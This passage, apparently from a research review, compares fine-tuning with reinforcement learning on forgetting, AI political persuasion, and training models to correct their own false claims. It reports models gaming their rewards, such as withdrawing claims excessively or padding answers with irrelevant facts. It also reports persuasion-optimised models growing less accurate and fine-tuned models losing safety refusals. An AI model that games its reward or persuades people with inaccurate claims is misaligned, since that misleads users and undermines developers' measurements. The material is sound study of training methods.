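Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm run here without a baseline, forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO in most cases, but they usually learned less, and much less on arithmetic. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Training on fresh samples seems to have protected the models' old abilities, while the comparison with a baseline mostly helped them learn the new one.

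Fine-tuning a model on its own text can also cause heavy forgetting. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions five times before training, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, which is the simplest form of filtered fine-tuning on a model's own samples. The smallest Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on knowledge questions this way, compared with 28.9 when it was trained on the larger model's text. Drawing new samples at the start of every epoch (one pass over the data) reduced the forgetting to little or none, with about the same gain on the trained task.

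The starting model already gives its own text a high probability, so that text should be a safe target, as in the digit experiment. The damage probably happens during training, before the model reaches the target. For their smaller models, Chen and colleagues used a learning rate (which sets the size of each update) 20 times as high as for the larger ones, and they trained twice on the same fixed set. A lower rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then fell short on the new task even after ten passes through the data.

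Chen and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of forgetting, modelling old and new behaviour as bell curves. If one curve has to represent both, the reinforcement learning objective (reverse KL) causes slightly more forgetting than the supervised one (forward KL). If the model has a separate curve for new behaviour, reinforcement learning moves that curve and leaves the old one nearly untouched, while supervised training takes probability from the old one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning's pressure on the old curve becomes exponentially small as the two curves move apart. But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that such comparisons can also depend on the targets, since reinforcement learning may fit a mixture that already includes the old behaviour while supervised training fits only new data.

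### Is drift really the cause?

The evidence linking KL divergence to forgetting is weaker than the evidence for the advantage of fresh samples. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, but they pooled three tasks with very different scales. Fine-tuned models drifted by hundreds of nats on arithmetic but by less than 50 on knowledge, so a weak overall correlation is not surprising. The knowledge task itself is a bigger problem for the theory, because the smallest Llama drifted less when trained on its own samples than on the larger model's text, yet forgot more.

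*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relation between drift and forgetting on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. More drift went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six models, so neither result is very reliable. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on scientific questions and again found that the model learned faster and forgot more with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. It reports that supervised training also disrupted more of the internal circuits behind old abilities, which may explain forgetting that output drift does not.

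A guarantee about an old task requires measuring drift on that task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the change in the average score on an old task. If the task awards 0 or 1, the bound is √(KL/2), where KL is the drift per reply on the old task's prompts. A drift of 0.02 nats therefore allows a change of at most ten percentage points. Small drift on angry forum messages doesn't guarantee a small change on harmful requests, even with reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' bell-curve simulation, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting once the new behaviour was far enough from anything the model already did.

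### How much of the forgetting is bad tuning

The strongest challenge comes from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, in which Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several of these comparisons and found that supervised fine-tuning on other writers' text need not cause much forgetting. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use, reducing the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update) lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points, or about one question on the 97-question test, and prevented a loss of 9.27 points on the old tasks.

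Joshi and colleagues also retested the worst case in *Retaining by Doing*, where Llama 3.1 8B lost 38.5 points after training on knowledge questions. With different settings, supervised training gained more than their rerun of the original baseline, matched GRPO on the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Developers usually pick the settings that score highest on the new task, and the results show that this can sacrifice a lot of old ability for a negligible gain.

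This makes it hard to treat forgetting as an unavoidable result of training on outside text, but the source of the text may still matter. Joshi and colleagues' main comparison was with on-policy self-distillation, which tolerated a wider range of settings but could also cause severe forgetting. Their main tasks were chemistry, tool use and bar-exam questions, not mathematics, where Shenfeld and colleagues saw the steepest losses despite trying many settings. Tuning for retention also works only if the developer tests the abilities that matter. The forum operator could choose settings that preserve general knowledge without noticing that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

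### Samples borrowed from a reinforcement-trained model

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, tried a method between training on outside text and reinforcement learning. They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a pretrained model, so their experiment provides little evidence about damage to alignment. They trained it on mathematical problems in German and tested it on school-level problems in ten languages.

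| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct outside solutions | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples from the reinforcement-trained model | 66.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 71.5 |

Changing the source of the solutions closed about four-fifths of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the samples behind the 66.8% came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so getting that result requires running reinforcement learning first, which already produces the better model. Huang and colleagues did not report filtering the pretrained model's own samples, which would have been a fairer test of filtering. They also used a learning rate 20 times as high for supervised training as for reinforcement learning, so Joshi and colleagues' objection may apply here too.

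Reinforcement learning also changed the language the model wrote in during this experiment. On a harder set of problems, the pretrained model answered German questions in German 94.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on German solutions raised this to 99.1%, but reinforcement learning on German problems reduced it to zero, as the model switched to other languages for its reasoning. When the researchers added a reward for staying in the question's language, the model did so again, but its average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 52.0%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 30.6% on the same problems, so switching languages explains only part of reinforcement learning's advantage. The change would still be unacceptable on a German forum, and a test that measured only accuracy would not detect it.

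### Ways to limit the damage

A developer who wants to use outside text has several ways to protect an aligned model besides rewriting the text. The simplest is a low learning rate, but training takes longer. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained very small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a set loss. Smaller updates preserved more English, with diminishing returns, but needed more steps. Adding replay (continued practice on old material, here through a KL penalty) allowed a higher learning rate without the usual forgetting.

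Replay is hard to do in practice because companies rarely release the data they trained on. The model can generate substitute data by answering the kinds of prompts it was trained on earlier. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) took 5% of a set of safety prompts, had its models write new responses, and added these to the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. This helped prevent the loss of safety. The forum operator could do the same with a few hundred harmful requests and the aligned model's own refusals, after checking that the refusals are good. Another option is a KL penalty against the starting model, which would protect refusals more directly if the operator also applied it on harmful requests.

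Other remedies restrict what fine-tuning can change. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, forgets less but also tends to learn less, according to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026). LoRA didn't prevent the safety losses in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, which all used it. When they trained all the parameters on GSM8K instead, safety under jailbreaks fell to 37%, compared with 55% with LoRA.

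Another approach gives less weight to tokens with a high loss. This would work well in the forum example, because "Ugh" and "mate" contribute nothing to civility, but badly for a medical model that has to learn unfamiliar drug names, because the names themselves would have a high loss.

The developer can also leave the aligned model unchanged and give it a fine-tuned model's output as context for its own answer. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes this as a remedy for the loss of general abilities after supervised fine-tuning, which it measured at 33.2 points on average. For the forum, the fine-tuned model would draft each reply in the style of the site's regulars and the aligned model would write the version that users see, so every reply would require running both models.

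## Political persuasion measured on human readers

In the hate-speech experiment, the classifier that supplied PPO's reward also scored the results, so the size of PPO's advantage with real users is unknown. Research on political persuasion can avoid this problem by asking people their opinion before and after reading a model's text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, did this with 19 models to estimate how much influence such systems could have. Part of their study compares fine-tuning on successful conversations with selection by a reward model. The property being controlled is a shift in the reader's opinion, and readers provide the label.

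### Measuring a change of opinion

British adults rated a political position from 0 to 100 by answering three questions, such as whether the policy would have good consequences. They then discussed it with a model for two to ten turns and answered the same questions again. A control group talked to a model about a harmless topic, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference in points between the two groups' average final ratings.

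Conversations lasted about seven turns and nine minutes on average, although participants earned their fee after two turns. In a follow-up a month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained, so the ratings measured more than momentary politeness toward the model. They are less informative about people outside a survey, who may not want to discuss politics with a model for nine minutes.

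### Two uses of the same conversations

The comparison used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues had fine-tuned the pretrained versions on 100,000 general conversations, much less additional training than a commercial chat model gets. Both training methods used data from an earlier study in which people had talked to 13 models.

For filtered fine-tuning, the researchers dropped the six models whose conversations had persuaded people less than a fixed message written by GPT-4o. They then predicted each remaining participant's final rating from the starting rating, the issue and personal characteristics such as age and party. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the actual rating exceeded the prediction by the most. This left 10,302 conversations, and they used 9,270 of them for training.

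Models wrote the persuasive side of these conversations, but most of that text came from models other than the ones being trained. Judging by the sample sizes, GPT-4o took part in about 76% of the conversations eligible for selection and the larger Llama in about 10%. The smaller Llama was one of the six dropped models, so it trained entirely on other models' text.

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations, including unsuccessful ones. From a partial conversation, it predicted how far the person's opinion would eventually move. During the test, Llama generated 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted opinion change.

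This is best-of-n rather than reinforcement learning, although the paper counts it as post-training. The experiment therefore shows how useful the reward was for choosing replies, but gives only indirect evidence about what PPO or GRPO would have achieved with it. The reward model was also probably far more capable than the smaller Llama, so the results may reflect that difference as well as the two ways of using a label.

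### Selection worked and imitation did not

The researchers tested four versions of each Llama model: unmodified, fine-tuned, with reward-model selection, and with both fine-tuning and selection. In total, 19,337 people talked to one of them. The table also includes the commercial models, which the researchers tested only with selection.

| Models | Method | Effect without it | Added effect | p |
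|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama models | Best of 12 by reward model | 7.3 | +2.32 | below .001 |
| Two Llama models | Fine-tuning on selected conversations | 7.3 | +0.26 | .230 |
| Commercial models, second study | Best of 12 by reward model | – | −0.08 | .864 |
| Commercial models, third study | Best of 20 by reward model | – | +0.80 | below .001 |
| Commercial models, weighted average | Best of 12 or 20 by reward model | 9.8 | +0.63 | .003 |

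The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. For fine-tuning, the reported values imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7 points. The experiment was therefore large enough to show that a gain near 2.32 points is very unlikely. Selection raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which Hackenburg and colleagues describe as at least equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

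Fine-tuning also did not noticeably change how much selection added (p = .558), although a difference of half a point would have been easy to miss. But in the hate-speech experiment, PPO gained much less when it followed fine-tuning on crowd workers' replies.

The 0.26 points for fine-tuning combine the effect of training with that of different prompts. Participants talking to a model without fine-tuning were randomly assigned one of eight prompts, most of which described a style of argument, but the sample tables list no such assignment for the fine-tuned models. Some prompts helped and others hurt, so the net effect of the prompts is probably modest, but it could hide a small benefit or harm from fine-tuning. The estimate for selection doesn't have this problem, because the versions with and without selection used the same prompts.

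### Why the filter may have removed so little

People change their ratings for many reasons unrelated to the quality of an argument. The standard error of one comparison in the study implies that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points even after adjusting for starting ratings. Selecting the conversations with the best outcomes therefore also selects people who happened to be easy to persuade.

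Suppose the persuasiveness of the conversations themselves has a standard deviation of 2 points (an invented figure), and that both distributions are bell-shaped. The top quarter of outcomes then averages about 19 points above expectation. But the text accounts for only 2²/15², or 1.8%, of the variation, so the selected conversations are only 0.34 points more persuasive than average. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain 0.34 points from the filter. With a standard deviation of 4 points, it would gain about 1.4.

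The reward model learned from equally noisy ratings, but fitting it to tens of thousands of conversations averages out much of the noise. Choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies then takes advantage of even small differences that the reward model has learned. A model trained on filtered conversations, by contrast, keeps most of the weaknesses of the average conversation.

Noise in the label doesn't fully explain the result, however, because the models that wrote the training text were somewhat more persuasive than the Llamas. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points in the third study. If that figure is comparable with the Llamas' 7.3 points in the second study, imitating even GPT-4o's average conversations should have added more than a point. The fine-tuned models seem to have copied some of GPT-4o's habits but not the ones that persuade people.

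The fine-tuned models' factual accuracy supports this reading. Fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. In the first study, that share had been 85% for GPT-4o, 74% for the larger Llama and 69% for the smaller one, so fine-tuning moved the models closer to GPT-4o, which wrote most of their training text. The difference in prompts could also have contributed, because instructions to supply a lot of information made several models less accurate.

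As in the hate-speech experiment, the researchers did not fine-tune a model on an unfiltered sample for comparison. They also did not train a Llama model only on its own successful conversations, so the result provides little evidence about filtering a model's own samples.

### Selection adds less to models with more training

The reward model added an average of 0.63 points to the commercial models, about a quarter of what it added to the Llamas. The commercial models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 that their developers had already trained extensively. The reward model had no measurable effect on them in the second study, but fewer than 700 people talked to each version. The confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.8 points, which includes the gain of 0.80 found in the third study.

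Hackenburg and colleagues tentatively suggest that developers' training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model has less variation to select from. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. The gain from picking the best candidate is proportional to the spread of the scores and depends much less on the number of candidates. If nothing else differed, the commercial models' gain of 0.80 points with 20 candidates would mean that their replies varied in persuasiveness about 30% as much as the Llamas' did.

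This limit is separate from a high base rate, because a model could produce a dozen versions of the same reply even if all of them were far less persuasive than the model could make them. Every candidate also followed the same instructions about how to argue, which further reduced the variety for all the models.

The experiment does not separate a lack of variety from other possible causes. The reward model was trained on conversations with GPT-4o and mostly weaker models, so it may have been worse at ranking replies from GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. People may also be harder to persuade further once a conversation has shifted their views by ten points.

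If the explanation based on variety is right, earlier training can weaken selection by reward as well as make a model more vulnerable to filtered fine-tuning. Filtered fine-tuning can damage the model, whereas best-of-n leaves it unchanged and only improves its output less. Reinforcement learning would probably become less effective too, because it also learns from differences in reward between samples. Before paying for any training, an operator could check this cheaply for an aligned model on the forum by generating a dozen replies to each of several hundred messages and measuring how much the scores differ among replies to the same message.

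### The loss of accuracy

To measure accuracy, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate every factual claim from 0 to 100, and counted claims rated above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

Reward-model selection reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. The reward model predicted opinion change, so the selection did not favor true claims over equally convincing false ones.

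Accuracy fell more between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained itself. The March 2025 version moved opinion 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the two versions to show whether fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or something else caused the change.

The false claims themselves may not have persuaded anyone. When the researchers told the larger Llama to invent evidence, accuracy fell by 2.51 percentage points compared with an instruction to use real evidence. Persuasion also fell, by 0.73 points, though this could be chance (p = .157). Across the study, conditions with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, but having more inaccurate claims did not help when the total number of claims was held constant. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean toward the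 view that inaccuracy is a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion, but the loss of accuracy still matters when choosing a training method.

### A study in which supervised training helped

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse. In their study, 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues and rated their agreement before and after each text. A control group read neutral texts, while the other participants read texts adapted to their profiles. No participants conversed with a model.

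The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been made compliant, and trained it on arguments from a dataset that Anthropic had released with an earlier persuasion study. They do not describe keeping only the successful arguments, so this was supervised fine-tuning on persuasive writing in general rather than filtered fine-tuning in the strict sense.

They then trained the resulting model with a variant of DPO, a preference optimisation method. They used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' ratings more than the other. The model therefore also learned from the less persuasive argument in each pair, but it trained on fixed texts instead of fresh samples.

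| Text | Readers | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 156 | 0.056 | 0.153 |
| Compliant starting model | 164 | 0.103 | 0.251 |
| After supervised training | 175 | 0.178 | 0.257 |
| After preference optimisation as well | 176 | 0.185 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | 0.202 |

Supervised training raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = .006), while preference optimisation added only 0.03 (p = .807). Preference optimisation may still help, because the group sizes imply a 95% confidence interval for its effect of roughly −0.05 to 0.06 on the study's own scale, and the top of that range is more than three-quarters of the gain from supervised training. Dalmiere and colleagues also note that both stages used the same dataset, so supervised training may already have produced most of the gain available from it. They did not test preference optimisation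 without supervised training first, so it is unclear whether it could have produced the same gain by itself.

Some of the other results are reasons for caution. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, even though the model was told to persuade and given information about each reader. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, a fixed message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points relative to the control group, so the absence of a conversation can't by itself explain the null result for GPT-4. The analysis also violated several assumptions of the planned statistical test. In a supplementary model that adjusts for starting attitudes, preference optimisation is well below supervised training at every level examined, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages in the table. The researchers did not preregister the study.

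Dalmiere and colleagues measured an effect of 0.30 standard deviations with supervised training, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured 2.32 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations, with a reward model. This difference does not mean that supervised training worked better, because Dalmiere and colleagues averaged ten ratings per person, whereas each person in the Hackenburg study rated a single issue. Averaging removes some of the random variation, which makes the same shift in opinion look larger in standard deviations.

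### Assigning credit within a conversation

The two studies differ in their starting models, training text, participants and use of the label, so any explanation of their conflicting results is partly a guess. One plausible factor is the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out how much each of the many replies in a conversation contributed to its one final outcome. Dalmiere and colleagues did not face this problem because each of their texts stood alone.

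Suppose the forum's model writes seven replies to an angry user, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the conversation ends well if at least five are good. This happens 23% of the time, and these successful conversations contain an average of 5.3 good replies. A filter that keeps these conversations also keeps their bad replies, and fine-tuning weights all the replies equally. A model that imitated these conversations perfectly would still write a bad reply 24% of the time. If the operator repeated the procedure with fresh conversations from the improved model, 17% of replies would still be bad, because a conversation can succeed with two bad replies. The example assumes a perfectly reliable outcome, and noise would leave more bad replies in the training data.

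An accurate score for each reply would avoid this. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was trained on partial conversations paired with their eventual outcomes, also without separate labels for individual replies. From many examples, it could learn which replies tend to precede better outcomes. The critic in PPO makes the same kind of prediction.

A scorer's usefulness also depends on what it predicts. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a benchmark for reinforcement learning over several turns, observes that even the best models of its time rarely asked clarifying questions or took early steps that would help them later. On the forum, asking a user which post the moderator deleted might not calm anyone down immediately, but it makes a useful answer possible. A model that predicts how the conversation will end could score that question higher than a classifier that scores only the tone of each reply.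 The benchmark's toolkit includes methods that learn such predictions from recorded conversations and methods that adjust the model's choice of replies more directly.

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model learned to predict how conversations would end if ordinary models wrote all the remaining replies, but in the test the reward model also chose every later reply. Its predictions could therefore be wrong about opening replies that work only when followed by skilful ones. Repeated reinforcement learning can correct for this by collecting new conversations and updating the predictions as the model changes, which best-of-n with a fixed reward model doesn't do.

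The two arms of that experiment also differed in more than credit assignment. The reward model learned from failures, was itself a large model and chose among 12 replies at every turn, while the fine-tuned model wrote only one. The forum operator could isolate the effect of scoring each turn by fine-tuning two copies of the civil-reply model on the forum's conversations. One copy would train on every reply in the successful conversations, and the other on the same number of individually high-scoring replies. Human raters would then judge both copies.

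## Reducing false statements in an instruction-tuned model

In the persuasion experiments, each rating covered a whole conversation. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) instead labeled individual factual claims as true or false. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, to correct or withdraw its own false claims, mainly with reinforcement learning. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on text the same model had written for the same task. Supervised fine-tuning helped this time, but much less than reinforcement learning.

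### Four probes in place of a fact-checker

The researchers, all at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave Gemma about 21,000 prompts asking for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine and law. Each answer contained about 65 checkable claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, checked every claim twice with web search and found 65% supported and 23% unsupported. The researchers counted the unsupported claims as false.

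The researchers then showed Gemma each false claim and asked the model to keep, correct or withdraw it, and Gemini graded the responses. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the withdrawals were acceptable. Withdrawing a claim only requires recognising that it is wrong, not supplying the right fact. In one example, the trained model had written that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. It then wrote that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the reader to check. Gemini accepted the withdrawal because the Commission blocked the merger in 2019.

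Reinforcement learning needs millions of these grades, and getting them from Gemini would have cost at least $344,000 for the first 300 updates. The researchers so trained four probes, small classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Activations can contain information about whether a claim is false even when the model's output does not reflect it. One probe finds the claims, and another estimates the probability that each is false. The other two estimate the probability that Gemini would accept a given correction or withdrawal. Computing rewards with the probes cost about $3,800 for the same 300 updates.

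Asking Gemma to rate its own responses from 1 to 10 worked much worse than using the probes. When the researchers picked one response from 256, picking with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picking by Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training against Gemma's ratings made the model produce more false claims.

### The price of a withdrawal

During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a probe flags claims that are at least 70% likely to be false, and the model writes 32 responses to each flagged claim. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its own activations.

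The reward for a specific correction is the probe's estimated probability of success, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. To calculate the reward for a withdrawal, the training program takes the estimated probability, subtracts an adjustable penalty, applies the same limits and multiplies the result by 0.65. The reward is zero for keeping the claim and −0.2 for an unreadable response. The penalty starts at zero. After each round of sampling, it changes by 0.2 times the difference between the share of withdrawals and the 40% target, rising when the share exceeds the target.

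Suppose a withdrawal has a 90% chance of success. With no penalty, it earns a reward of 0.585, so a correction earns more only if its chance of success is above 58.5%. With a penalty of 0.3, the withdrawal earns 0.39, so a correction with a lower chance of success can earn more. Because training compares responses to the same claim, it can favour corrections where they are likely to succeed and withdrawals elsewhere.

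The penalty seems to have been necessary. At the start, the model fixed 4% of the false claims that the probe had flagged and properly withdrew 13%. After 60 updates it fixed only 3% and withdrew 50%, because withdrawing was the easiest way to earn a reward. By update 96 it fixed 10% and withdrew 21%, probably because the penalty had risen. When training ended at update 360, it fixed 17% and withdrew 36%.

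The reward does not increase when the model keeps a true claim. Before training, the model kept 37% of the true claims that the probe had flagged by mistake, and afterwards it kept none. This did little harm here because the probe wrongly flagged only about 1.3 claims per answer, while it correctly flagged nearly ten. A less precise probe would make the problem worse.

### What the supervised models trained on

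In the first supervised experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on the data they had used to train the correction probe. Across the various settings they tried, 1,000 to 3,000 updates improved the rate of successful corrections by only about 2–4%.

The second experiment added withdrawals. The researchers trained for two passes over the data at two learning rates. The higher rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, often produced a model that wrote gibberish. The lower rate, 6 × 10⁻⁶, was stable, and they evaluated the model trained at that rate with a single random seed. They multiplied the loss on withdrawals by 0.65 to imitate the balance in the reward.

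Prasad and colleagues almost certainly trained only on the successful responses, which makes their method filtered fine-tuning on the model's own samples, although they say they used the "entire" probe datasets. Training took 2,756 updates of 128 examples over two passes, or about 176,400 examples per pass. The full datasets held about 659,000 graded responses, of which 176,537 were successes.

If the supervised data excluded the failed corrections, both methods used the same label. Gemini's grades selected the supervised data directly, and the probes approximated those grades to provide the reward. If the data included the failures, nearly three-quarters of its corrections would have missed the error, and we could learn very little about filtering from the experiment.

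### The reductions compared

The researchers tested each model on 999 new prompts in two ways. In the first, the system inserted the model's correction or withdrawal into the answer, and the model continued from there. In the second, the system recorded the correction or withdrawal separately and left the answer unchanged. The table gives the reduction in false claims relative to untrained Gemma without the system. A successful correction or withdrawal counts as removing a false claim. The figures for untrained Gemma and the last figure in the table are calculated from the paper's detailed counts.

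| Training | Responses inserted (%) | Responses kept separate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 6 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 39.4 | 9.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, one response per claim | 57 | 31 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 32 | 58 | 33 |

Much of the headline 58% reduction did not require training. Once a correction is in the text, the model is less likely to build on the error and may become more careful in general. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a summary for a wider audience, attributes a 24.9% reduction in the untrained model to this effect. Relative to the untrained model, filtered fine-tuning achieved about a third of reinforcement learning's gain with inserted responses and about an eighth with separate ones.

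Reinforcement learning also reduced the false claims in the model's original answers by 10%, although the reward applied only to its responses to flagged claims. Filtered fine-tuning did not reduce false claims in the original answers. The paper reports a reduction of −0.01% for this method, but the components add up to the reported totals only if the figure is about −1.3%, which would mean a slight increase in false claims.

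Gemini graded all the results, so any consistent mistakes would affect both methods. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand. Reinforcement learning left most standard test scores nearly unchanged, though the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell two points. The researchers report no such tests for the supervised model. When responses were inserted, a mistaken withdrawal near the beginning derailed the rest of the answer in about 3% of cases. In one, the model denied knowing a real court case and then kept retracting what it wrote about it.

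### Why filtering helped, and why it helped less

In the hate-speech and persuasion experiments, other people or mostly other models had written the filtered text. Here the starting model wrote it while doing the same task the researchers later tested. As a result, training imposed little unfamiliar style, and the label marked the exact skill the researchers wanted.

Fine-tuning on another model's text also trains on that model's errors. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) fine-tuned a customer-support agent on filtered text from a teacher model whose answers still contained false statements. An agent trained with GRPO made false statements less often than both the teacher and the supervised agent. Starting GRPO from the supervised agent instead of the original model produced an agent that answered customers in text less often, possibly because the supervised agent had learned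 from the teacher when to answer.

For Gemma, the amount of training is one obvious reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning used 11.8 million responses (360 batches of 32,768), and the model generated new ones throughout training. Filtered fine-tuning used about 176,000 responses from the original model and trained on each one twice.

The filtered data also didn't show how often corrections fail. Only 15% of attempted corrections succeeded, but corrections made up 43% of the successful responses. A model that can't tell which of its corrections are right would learn from this data to attempt them almost as often as withdrawals. As in the earlier lever example, filtering preserved a risky choice in proportion to its successes. Reinforcement learning instead lowers the probability of corrections that usually fail.

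Repeated filtering with the probes would separate these explanations. In each round, the researchers could have scored fresh responses with the probes and fine-tuned the model on the best ones. The scoring would have taken as little compute as it did for the reward. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) includes a repeated filter of this kind in its comparison with GRPO. Without one here, and with only two learning rates and one seed, the gap probably overstates the advantage of reinforcement learning over a well-designed filter.

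### Fewer errors by saying less

Any method that rewards accuracy has to deal with answers that avoid false claims but don't help, such as a forum reply that says only "sorry to hear that" to someone who asked a question. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, the model could not increase its reward by writing shorter answers, because the reward applied only to its responses to flagged claims. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. The lower reward for withdrawing a claim also discouraged the model from giving up information it could correct.

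Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained on whole answers, where the trade-off is more direct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then fine-tuned it on the most accurate answer to each. They measured accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each against web search results. They then trained the fine-tuned model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on about 4,000 other questions. They therefore compare filtering alone with filtering followed by reinforcement learning.

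The basic reward is the number of true claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. A second term adds 0.1 if the starting model, acting as judge, prefers the answer to its own. An optional third term rewards detail in proportion to the logarithm of one plus the number of true claims. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each model's answers were better than the starting model's.

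| Training | Share of claims that are true (%) | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Preferred to starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | about 14 | 51.0 |
| Then GRPO for accuracy only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Then GRPO for accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| Then GRPO for accuracy, relevance and detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

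Filtering made the answers more accurate but removed a quarter of their true claims. Part of the reason may be that accuracy varies more by chance in short answers. If each claim independently has a 45% chance of being true, the accuracy of a five-claim answer has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for a 45-claim answer. The most accurate of ten answers will then often be a short one that scored well by chance, even if short answers are no more reliable claim by claim.

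A developer could reduce this bias by selecting answers with the combined score instead of accuracy alone. Chen and colleagues did not try this for fine-tuning, but they did require the two answers in each DPO pair to be within about 10% of each other in length. The DPO model was nearly as accurate as the main GRPO model and gave 25.7 true claims per answer. But GPT-4o rated its answers above the starting model's only 37.8% of the time, so matching lengths did not prevent a loss of overall quality.

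Reinforcement learning increased detail even without the third term. Adding 1 to the denominator may have helped, because a single true claim scores only 0.5 while ten score 0.91. Rewarding detail directly had a much larger effect. At the weight used in the last row, going from 29 to 44 true claims adds about 0.04 to the reward, as much as a gain of four percentage points in accuracy. The model made many more true claims, but also more false ones, and GPT-4o rated the answers less favorably. Some of the added facts were true but irrelevant, a form of reward exploitation that a later section covers.

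These results depend on automatic judges, and Chen and colleagues had no human ratings. They did use different models to run VeriScore in training and in evaluation, so the gains are less likely to have come from one checker's mistakes.

### Learning when not to answer

When a model answers a short factual question, saying "I don't know" is the equivalent of leaving out a doubtful detail. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on each model's own reasoning. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a false answer. For the fine-tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each question and trained the model on one that reached the correct answer. If none did, they trained it on one that ended in "I don't know".

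| Model and training | False answers (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 53.1 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, filtered | 56.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 20.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 61.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, filtered | 48.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 12.9 | 18.6 |

The filter's rule encourages guessing. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly has a 92% chance of giving at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, so the training data would usually contain a confident correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, answering raises the average reward only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A stricter rule for the filter, such as keeping an answer only when most samples are correct, would make the two methods more similar.

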